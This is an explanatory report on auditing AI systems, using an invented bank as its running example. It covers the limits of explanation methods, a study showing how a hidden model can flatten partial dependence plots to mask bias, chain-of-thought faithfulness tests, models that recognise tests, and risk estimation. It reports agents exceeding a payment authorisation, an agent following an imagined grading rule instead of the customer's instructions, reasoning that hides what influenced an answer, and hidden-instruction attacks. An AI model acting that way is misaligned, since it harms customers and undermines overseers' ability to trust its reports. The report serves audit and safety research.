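The researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose.

When explanation methods disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. In *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, tested the methods against a known answer. They generated artificial data with 50 inputs and set the importance of each one themselves. They then trained four kinds of model and compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true ranking, repeating the exercise 500 times. When the inputs were independent, every method recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. When the inputs were mildly correlated, with a typical correlation of 0.2, the median rank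 correlation with the true ranking usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. In some runs, the rank correlation was negative.

This happens because these methods fill in values without accounting for correlations between them. A loan's size and its monthly repayment normally rise together, but the software may combine a £50,000 loan with a £40 repayment. The model's training data contained no such application, so its estimate means little. Some versions of SHAP respect correlations, but Cickovic and Serafino consider them too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use.

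Their test may be somewhat harsh because it compares each explanation with the process that generated the data, whereas an auditor wants to know how the model works. A model trained on correlated inputs can rely on different inputs from the ones that determine the outcome, and an explanation that correctly reported this would score lower.

### Hiding bias from a plot

A dishonest company can exploit the same weakness. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To plot the effect of age, the software sets every applicant's age to 20, averages the model's estimates, then does the same for 21, 22 and so on:

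PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(age = *v*, other inputs of applicant *i*).

Many of these applicants cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a bank account for 30 years. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) trained a second model to recognise impossible combinations. The altered system returns the original prediction when a case looks real and a value that flattens the plot when it looks artificial.

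Suppose the bank's model estimates a 15 per cent risk for real 20-year-olds, and the bank wants the plot to show 8 per cent at every age. If 40 per cent of the records still look real after the software sets the age to 20, the system must return *g* for the other 60 per cent, where

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × *g* = 8%, so *g* ≈ 3.3%.

The plot shows no effect of age, and real 20-year-olds still get 15 per cent.

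Xin and colleagues tried this on 100,000 French car insurance records. As reproduced in the Actuaries Institute's *Why AI Interpretations Might Be Lying to You*, the plotted line rose with age from 0.140 to 0.160 before the change and stayed near 0.142 after it. They also flattened the plots for age and race in the COMPAS data. The method did not need strong correlations. In simulated data where every pair of inputs had a correlation of only 0.3, the altered system kept 92 per cent of the original predictions and still produced misleading plots. It also made an input with no influence look important.

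Earlier researchers had fooled LIME and SHAP in a similar way, since both also question the model about artificial cases.

Huang and Hooker warn in *When AI Transparency Backfires* that boards and regulators may approve a plot without ever examining the decisions. Under guidance for US state insurance regulators, insurers that use certain complex models are expected to supply such plots. Huang and Hooker's work appeared in an insurance journal in 2025, and Wharton, the business school where Hooker teaches, publicised it in May 2026. The experiments show what a company could do, but they are not evidence that any company has done it.

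Plots can also hide bias by accident. If the bank's model adds 4 points to young applicants' risk in one region and subtracts 4 in an equally large one, the average line is flat. Xin and colleagues recommend drawing a separate line for each applicant, which would reveal the opposite effects. No plot or attribution can identify an input that the model never receives. Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card controversy of 2019, when women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles although gender was not an input.

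### The case for limited use

Defenders of these methods can accept these criticisms and still use them. If the inputs' effects are additive, a partial dependence plot recovers the shape of each effect exactly. An engineer looking for faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself, and if an attribution gives great weight to an application's reference number, she has good reason to check the data. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated inputs, such as everything about existing debt, and reporting one figure for each group. This loses detail but avoids dividing the attribution between inputs that move together.

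Huang and Hooker would still use the plots as signals for someone to check against real decisions. Xin and colleagues are stricter and would use a complex model with added explanations only when accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is fairly low, because a simple model that people can read directly is sometimes just as accurate.

The stricter view seems right for a credit refusal, because the customer needs a reason she can rely on. She cannot tell from her Shapley values of 6 and 7 points whether paying off a debt would have changed the decision.

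### Does a language model's stated reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation of the answer, and *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it as one. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the other eight probably did not produce it.

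A more common test is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model's reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning cited such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

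In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the cases where a hint had changed their answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A bank customer who sees only the agent's reply would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

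These percentages depend heavily on the grader. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 cases to three automatic graders:

| Grader | Share of cases graded faithful | Qwen3.5-27B, one of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 97.5% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 98.9% (ranked 1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 68.3% (ranked 7th) |

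Most of the gap comes from what each grader counts as faithful. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the model gave the hint as a reason for its answer. A company could choose the grader that makes its model look best, so a faithfulness score means little without the grader's instructions.

The problem persists in newer models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports tests of thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them followed some wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the ones they followed. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so outside testers are grading that summary rather than the full reasoning.

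Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes similar behaviour with ordinary questions. Models often seemed to favour an answer because of how a question was phrased, and then produce reasoning that justified it.

More encouraging evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In August 2025 it argued that the usual hints are too easy, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes tests with clues that the models could use only by working through them in writing, such as a sum hidden in an email. In 21,272 such runs, the researchers found only three in which a model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps for working it out. A separate language model that read the reasoning correctly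 identified 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those in which it had not.

The models in METR's experiment are now old, and its prompts pushed them to use the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so. The detector would also raise many false alarms where misbehaviour is rare. If the bank's agent took a forbidden shortcut in 1 per cent of conversations, only about one flag in five would be correct.

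Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because simple influences can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, while a plan with several steps usually leaves traces. The bank could reasonably search its agent's reasoning for signs that the agent was working around a rule. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a customer's name, the bank should not treat that as evidence that the name had no effect on a refund.

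In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose two measures for tracking whether a model's written reasoning can still be monitored. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both. But reasoning can be clear and complete without being what produced the answer, and the researchers say developers also need to test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

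### What the bank can establish without an explanation

A counterfactual test changes an input and runs the system again. For example, the bank could rerun the refused application with smaller debts. If the estimate falls from 19 to 14 per cent with £4,000 less debt and to 11 per cent with £7,000 less, the bank can tell the applicant that the model would have accepted her with £7,000 less debt and everything else unchanged. This is true of the model however complex it is, but it does not show that she would have repaid.

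Counterfactual tests also need realistic changes. If the bank lowers an applicant's total debt, it must also lower her monthly repayments, or it will be testing an applicant who cannot exist. The bank has to run each version of a customer-service test many times, because the agent's reply can change by chance.

Outcome tests compare what happened to real people. Huang and Hooker recommend examining a model's outputs for defined groups of customers. Manipulating a plot cannot hide those outputs. The fairness measures in the previous section are outcome tests, and they can show that group B is refused too often without showing which input is responsible.

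Both kinds of test need complete logs, because the bank cannot rerun a decision without the exact inputs and settings behind it. These logs may be spread across several companies' servers, and Rao and colleagues identify logging across distributed infrastructure as a separate difficulty. If each company labels the same conversation differently, the bank may be unable to link the records even if it has all of them.

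### Three levels of access for auditors

How much an outside auditor can establish depends on what the bank and its suppliers let the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between querying a system, examining its internal workings, and studying the data and documents behind it.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it could reveal at the invented bank | What it leaves open |
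|---|---|---|---|
| Query ("black-box") | Outputs for chosen inputs | Whether smaller debts or a different name would change a decision | Failures that no query happens to trigger |
| Internal ("white-box") | The model's learned numbers and intermediate calculations | A hidden component that treats unrealistic applications differently | Where a learned pattern came from |
| Training data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Data, code, design records and the company's own test results | Default records distorted because staff rescheduled debts more readily for group A | How the finished system behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

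Internal access also allows stronger attacks. An auditor who can calculate how each word of a prompt shifts the model's output can search for a harmful prompt directly instead of guessing. But access to a model's internals does not make them simple. Xin and colleagues note that a company could train a single model to flatten its own plots, which would leave no separate component to find.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, since an altered model can answer artificial queries differently from real ones, and a company could connect the auditor to a different version than its customers use.

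An auditor can reduce both risks by rerunning a random sample of past applications from the bank's log and comparing the results with the recorded decisions. Any mismatch would need an explanation, such as an update or a staff member overruling the model. This check works well for the credit model, which should give the same estimate each time, but less well for the agent, whose replies vary and whose underlying model the bank can only query. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, because a finding of no problems is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only send queries.

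## How is unpredictable behaviour measured?

An auditor who reruns one of the bank's old customer-service conversations may get a different reply even though nothing is wrong. The difference could be due to chance or to a change the supplier made to the model. Behaviour can also be unpredictable because some failures are too rare to show up in testing, and because some systems behave differently with testers than with customers. Each of these problems needs to be measured differently.

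### Why identical requests get different answers

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes several reasons, besides the random choice of each token, why two runs of an agent can diverge. The software around the model may retrieve different documents or retry a failed step, and a tool may return new data because an account has changed. In the paper's customer-support example, the agent responds to the same message by asking a clarifying question in one run, checking the account in another and recommending that the case be passed to a person in a third. Testers can make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, but this can't keep a database unchanged or prevent a time-out.

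Answers can vary even at temperature zero, depending on how many requests a server is processing at once. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by an AI company, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, working out 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The number of requests affects which order the server uses.

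The order of addition usually has too small an effect to matter, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change which token the model picks when the top two are almost tied. Everything after that token may then differ. Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. Engineers can fix the order of addition, though this slows the model somewhat, but a bank that rents its model has to rely on the supplier to do it.

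### Average success and success every time

Testers can measure this variation by running the same task several times. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *pᵏ*. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time therefore has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent always succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other ten, its average is still 90 per cent, but it also succeeds all eight times on 90 per cent of tasks. The average alone can't distinguish these two agents, so testers have to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimated probability that *k* new runs would all succeed is

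(ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) / (ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs).

If a system succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, the estimated chance that two new runs both succeed is 15/28, or 54 per cent. Testers then average these estimates over all tasks.

Several recent benchmarks report both figures. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers financial auditing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and office support 20 times. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. The table shows results for the half of those tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee.

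| Benchmark | Model | Average success | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* (8 runs) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues (20 runs) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Rupawalla (8 runs) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 8% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 20% |

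Claude Opus 5.5 completed an average of 69 per cent of the auditing tasks per run, and 44 per cent of them in all eight runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 5 per cent in all eight, but its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 had almost the same average, but only Gemini had tasks that it completed in every run. An organisation could give Gemini those tasks and keep the rest for staff.

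An agent can also make the same mistake consistently. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the four models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. In another, Gemini 4 Argon found that approval for a payment was still pending but sent $51,800 anyway, when only $43,650 was authorised. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval. The benchmark has only 25 tasks of each type, which is too few to show which model is best at the conversational tasks.

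Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability *p* scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the outcome is always the same, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They also compare the order of an agent's actions and the cost across runs. They found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. The 15 models they tested are older than most of those in the table.

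The average success rate is the relevant figure for a customer who asks the bank one question. Success on every run matters more when an agent repeats a job, such as moving money between a customer's accounts every month.

### Detecting a silent model change

These estimates assume that the model stays the same between runs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At their peak, they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

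One changed reply proves nothing, because replies vary anyway, so the bank has to compare two samples. Suppose it sends a yes-or-no question to its supplier's model 200 times in January and 200 times in February, and the model answers "yes" 104 times and then 68 times. The rate has fallen from 52 to 34 per cent, and the average of the two is 43 per cent. If the model had not changed, the standard error of the difference would be

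√(0.43 × 0.57 × 2/200) ≈ 0.050, or 5 percentage points.

The 18-point drop is 3.6 times as large. Chance would produce a gap that wide about three times in 10,000.

The number of requests needed to detect a change in a model depends heavily on the prompt. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost tied, which they call border inputs. If the scores of two tokens differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the odds in favour of the leading token are e^(*d*/*T*) to 1. If an update raises *d* from 0 to 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, which would take thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 73 per cent. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal the update at that temperature, because the model would give the same answer before and after it.

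The software finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The software then records how often each answer occurs and compares these frequencies with later ones. On models that the researchers had deliberately altered, the method was about as accurate as the best methods that read token probabilities, which many suppliers don't disclose. It cost one-thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that needs only the model's replies. The researchers also tried it on 131 real endpoints.

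Checking for changes is even cheaper when the supplier discloses token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that a year of hourly checks costs $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. To limit false alarms, the software compared each set of 24 hourly results with the next 24 and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

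None of these methods shows what has changed or whether the model is now worse. New weights, a compressed version of the model, a different system prompt or new server hardware could each change the answers. The bank would treat a detected change as a reason to rerun its regression tests.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the bank tests 3,000 conversations and its agent never reveals another customer's account details. If the true rate of disclosure is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

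(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 conversations pass without a disclosure, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is 0.1 per cent, or 100 disclosures a month at the bank's volume of 100,000 conversations a month. To lower the bound to one disclosure a month, the bank would need 300,000 conversations without a disclosure, which is three months of traffic.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every disclosure. If the bank uses an LLM judge that catches 80 per cent of them, 3,000 conversations without a flag are consistent with up to 125 disclosures a month.

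### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that ends safely can still provide information about how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, estimate the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful reply. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large *n*,

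−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the test results.

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 customer messages. One in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many messages have reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula each further factor of ten does the same:

| Share of messages | Failure probability exceeded | Source |
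|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The bank should therefore expect about one message in a month's 100,000 conversations to have at least a 1-in-60 chance of making the agent fail each time it replies.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the worst risk 34 per cent of the time in one set of experiments, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which would be wrong if attackers adapted to the system or customers found new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also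 checked the forecasts against larger sets of machine-written prompts instead of real traffic, and the models they used are now old.

Importance sampling estimates the risk of a single prompt more efficiently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust a model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. They sample *k* replies from this version and correct for the difference:

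estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ [P(reply from real model) / P(reply from unsafe model)],

where the sum includes only harmful replies. Say the unsafe version reveals account details in 100 of 500 replies, each 2,000 times as likely to come from it as from the real model. The estimate is 100/2,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies to find one such case. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

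In the same study, the most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for only 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When the model generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of producing a harmful reply, while the riskiest of 25 rewordings had a 28 per cent chance. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in real use. However, estimates for a random 30 per cent of the rewordings were good predictors of the highest risk among the other 70 per cent.

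Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of rarer events by training an altered copy of a model to produce them. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this took on average less than one 800th of the computing that ordinary sampling would need. But the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters (learned numbers), far fewer than the leading models have. The altered copy may also miss one of the ways the real model can fail, which would probably make the estimate too low.

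The bank could not use either kind of altered model with a rented system, because both methods require access to the weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The software pauses partway through the replies and devotes more computation to those that seem likely to end in the failure. The bank would still need a supplier that let it continue a partly written reply.

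### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts fail if the system behaves differently during tests. Rao and colleagues cite models' ability to detect evaluations as one reason to keep measuring after release. The detector that Williams and colleagues used to tell tests from real conversations relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

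They also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it was being overseen or graded. These appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, but in 62 to 76 per cent of tests designed to reveal deception or cheating. Such thoughts can affect an agent's actions. While Rupawalla was developing the banking benchmark, a Gemini model considered paying a customer one credit of $204. It then reasoned that the evaluator "must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and made two payments of $121 and $83. The customer lost nothing, but the agent had followed an imagined grading rule instead of the customer's instructions.

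Rupawalla removed some of the clues, including an outdated payroll instruction that one agent had called "likely planted". In one task, agents speculated about the evaluation in both successful and unsuccessful runs, so such speculation does not by itself show that a result is wrong. Testers can measure how often it occurs and compare results with and without it, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

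### Replaying real conversations

A more direct remedy is to test with real conversations, as the OpenAI team did by replaying them through an unreleased model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. The rates of thoughts about oversight and other signs that the model recognized a test differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between the replays and real use.

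Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably also correlate well, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were more accurate than that simple forecast for only 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and were no more accurate overall.

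The replays were more accurate than the "no change" forecast for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. They are still valuable, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares most about large changes. The team froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release.

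Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that a perfect copy of the real service would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. However, the same automatic graders measured both the forecast and the real rates, so any misbehaviour they missed would be absent from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

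Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on outside data. If the bank replays a conversation about a blocked card, the new model may look up something the old one did not, and the account may have changed since. The bank therefore needs software that imitates the account system.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tools in about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. They showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had little information. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool calls, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These results are encouraging for coding, but nobody has shown that banking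 tools are as easy to imitate. The main forecasts also excluded business customers and companies that use OpenAI's models through an API, as the invented bank might do.

### Unknown failures and interacting agents

Evaluators must define a failure before they can estimate its rate. Reviewers who check for wrong fees and disclosed account details may not notice that an agent is discouraging customers from complaining. Williams and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search of replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Applied to an earlier release, the search would have found the browser-as-calculator habit in advance. This is only one success, however, and the fault was fairly common and already known to the team.

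A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how much is still undiscovered. The share of cases belonging to types not yet seen is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If the bank's reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find six kinds of fault that each occur once, about 0.2 per cent of conversations, or 200 a month, probably contain a kind of fault they have not yet seen. The estimate covers only faults that reviewers would recognise.

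Agents that each pass their own tests can also cause harm together. Naveed and colleagues note that changes to models, data pipelines and applications can introduce unexpected interactions and feedback loops. Suppose the bank's agent correctly refuses 99 per cent of invalid refund requests, and a customer's personal AI agent rewords each refused request and tries again. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The bank could limit the number of attempts once it knew about this pattern, but tests with single requests would not reveal it.

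Testers have to run the agents together to find such problems, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, not counting different versions or tasks. The bank can test its own agents this way, but it doesn't know which agents its customers will use next month.

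## How do test results become a risk estimate?

The bank can now estimate how often its agent fails, but most failures cost nothing. A customer who hears the wrong opening hours may check the website before leaving home. To estimate risk, the bank also needs to know how many failures harm somebody and how much each harm costs.

### From failure to harm to loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss from one automated decision as

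E[loss] = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × E[severity given harm],

where P means probability and E means average. Multiplying the result by the number of decisions, or exposure, gives the loss for a whole month. Suppose the agent fails in 2.4 per cent of its 100,000 conversations, the rate the bank found after correcting its LLM judge. If 1 per cent of the failures harm a customer, and each harm costs the bank an average of €200 in compensation and staff time, the expected loss is

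100,000 × 0.024 × 0.01 × €200 = €4,800 a month.

This gives 2,400 failures, 24 of them harmful. At an average of €200 each, the harmful failures cost the bank €4,800. That figure covers only the bank's own costs, and a customer who misses a rent payment may lose much more. Because €200 is an average, individual harms can also cost the bank far more than that. The total would be the same if 23 of the harms cost €50 each and the last cost €3,650.

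The middle factor depends on what happens before a failure reaches the customer, so the bank can reduce its losses without making the agent more accurate. Srivastava and Sah give the example of an imaginary lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with a model that fails on 3 per cent of them and a cost of $50,000 for each harm. If 85 per cent of failures cause harm because almost nobody checks them, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If staff catch all but 15 per cent, it is $225,000.

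This comparison assumes the same failure rate at both levels of automation, which may be wrong if a company tests a fully automated system more carefully. Srivastava and Sah also assume that harm occurs only after a failure. They leave empirical tests of their theory to others.

The formula is easy to misuse, as Srivastava and Sah do in their one real case. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to the expected loss and work backwards to a 98 per cent probability that the release would fail. But expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, and a release with a 1 per cent chance of failing could have cost just as much when it failed.

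The share of failures that cause harm is often harder to measure than the failure rate. If the bank follows up 200 failures and finds two harmful ones, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the share runs from 0.3 to 3.6 per cent. Even if the failure rate were exactly 2.4 per cent, the expected loss could be from about €1,300 to €17,100 a month.

### Harm without failure, and tests of safeguards

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system should be allowed to operate, extends the formula. It makes every factor depend on the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. It also adds two sources of harm that don't require a failure. The first is a system that does exactly what its owner intended and still hurts someone, as when the bank's agent correctly applies a charge that leaves a customer unable to pay for food. The second is misuse.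 If fraudsters try to trick the agent 50 times a month, succeed 2 per cent of the time and take an average of €3,000 per successful attempt, the bank loses another €3,000 a month that the original formula leaves out.

Srivastava recommends measuring how often failures become harms by causing failures on purpose and checking whether the safeguards stop them. In an invented example, 3 of 20 documents containing hidden instructions make a customer-service agent request a refund above its limit. Testers then force 25 such requests, and none leads to a payment. Twenty-five is too few, because the upper confidence limit for the share that lead to a payment is 13.7 per cent, and the company had decided in advance to accept no more than 10 per cent. After the company adds a separate payment check, independent testers force 60 requests, none of which leads to a payment, and the upper confidence limit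 falls to 6.0 per cent.

Monitoring reduces losses only if someone acts on it in time. Suppose the bank's staff detect 90 per cent of failures, respond in time to 80 per cent of those, and contain 90 per cent of the failures they respond to in time. They stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent, of all failures, and the expected loss falls from €4,800 to about €1,700. This assumes that the failures they stop would have been as harmful as the ones they miss. If staff mostly notice harmless mistakes, the true loss will be higher.

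Srivastava labels each part of R-BED as a specified core component, a proposal or an untested hypothesis. The formula is a core component. The extra routes to harm and the rules for how closely to monitor each risk are proposals. One hypothesis is that monitoring the most severe consequences first prevents more harm than monitoring the most frequent ones. Srivastava says that no part has been validated on real systems, and nobody has yet run any of the seven validation studies that the paper proposes.

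### The average month and the worst months

Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each month that a faulty update makes the agent give thousands of customers wrong advice, costing the bank €2 million. This adds 0.01 × €2,000,000, or €20,000, to the expected monthly loss, which rises to €24,800. Expected losses can be added even when the events are connected.

No actual month would cost €24,800. A month costs either about €4,800 or about €2 million, so the bank also needs a measure of tail risk, the size of losses in the worst small fraction of outcomes. If every ordinary month costs exactly €4,800, the worst 5 per cent of months consist of the 1 per cent with a faulty update and another 4 per cent without one. Their average is

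(1% × €2,004,800 + 4% × €4,800) / 5% = €404,800.

Financial analysts call this average the expected shortfall. A related measure, value at risk, is the loss that only the worst 5 per cent of months exceed. Here it would be €4,800, because a faulty update is rarer than one month in twenty, so a bank that reported only this figure would overlook its largest risk.

The average and the tail can support different decisions. Suppose the bank can pay for either extra staff review or staged releases. Extra review would halve its everyday losses. Staged releases would send each update to a few customers first, limiting the damage from a faulty one to €200,000.

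| Option | Monthly cost | Average month, including the cost | Average of the worst 5% of months, including the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €0 | €24,800 | €404,800 |
| Extra review | €2,000 | €24,400 | €404,400 |
| Staged releases | €19,000 | €25,800 | €63,800 |

Extra review has the lowest average monthly cost, and staged releases have the highest. A large bank that could easily absorb a €2 million loss might reasonably choose by average cost. A small bank that such a loss could ruin should pay for staged releases, which cost it only €1,000 a month more on average than making no change.

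The tail figure depends on the 1 per cent, which may be little more than a guess. Srivastava would report a tail measure only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise the bank should run a stress test to check whether it could survive a severe but plausible event. For example, it could work through what would happen if a faulty update went out on payday while the staff who could reverse it were away. This doesn't require a probability, and it might reveal that nobody else knows how to switch the agent off.

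### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into smaller events that are easier to observe. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose the bank receives a faulty update in one month out of ten. Its tests catch 80 per cent of these before release, and staff reverse half of the rest before they do serious damage. The probability of a serious incident is

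0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01,

which is the 1 per cent used above. The tree also shows what the bank could improve. If its tests caught 90 per cent of faulty updates, the probability would halve.

A fault tree starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. For example, an agent discloses one customer's account details to another if it opens the wrong account *and* the output filter misses the mistake. The agent might open the wrong account because it confuses two customers *or* because it follows a hidden instruction. If confusion causes eight such mistakes a month, hidden instructions cause two, and the filter misses 5 per cent of them, the expected number of disclosures is (8 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.5 a month, or one every two months.

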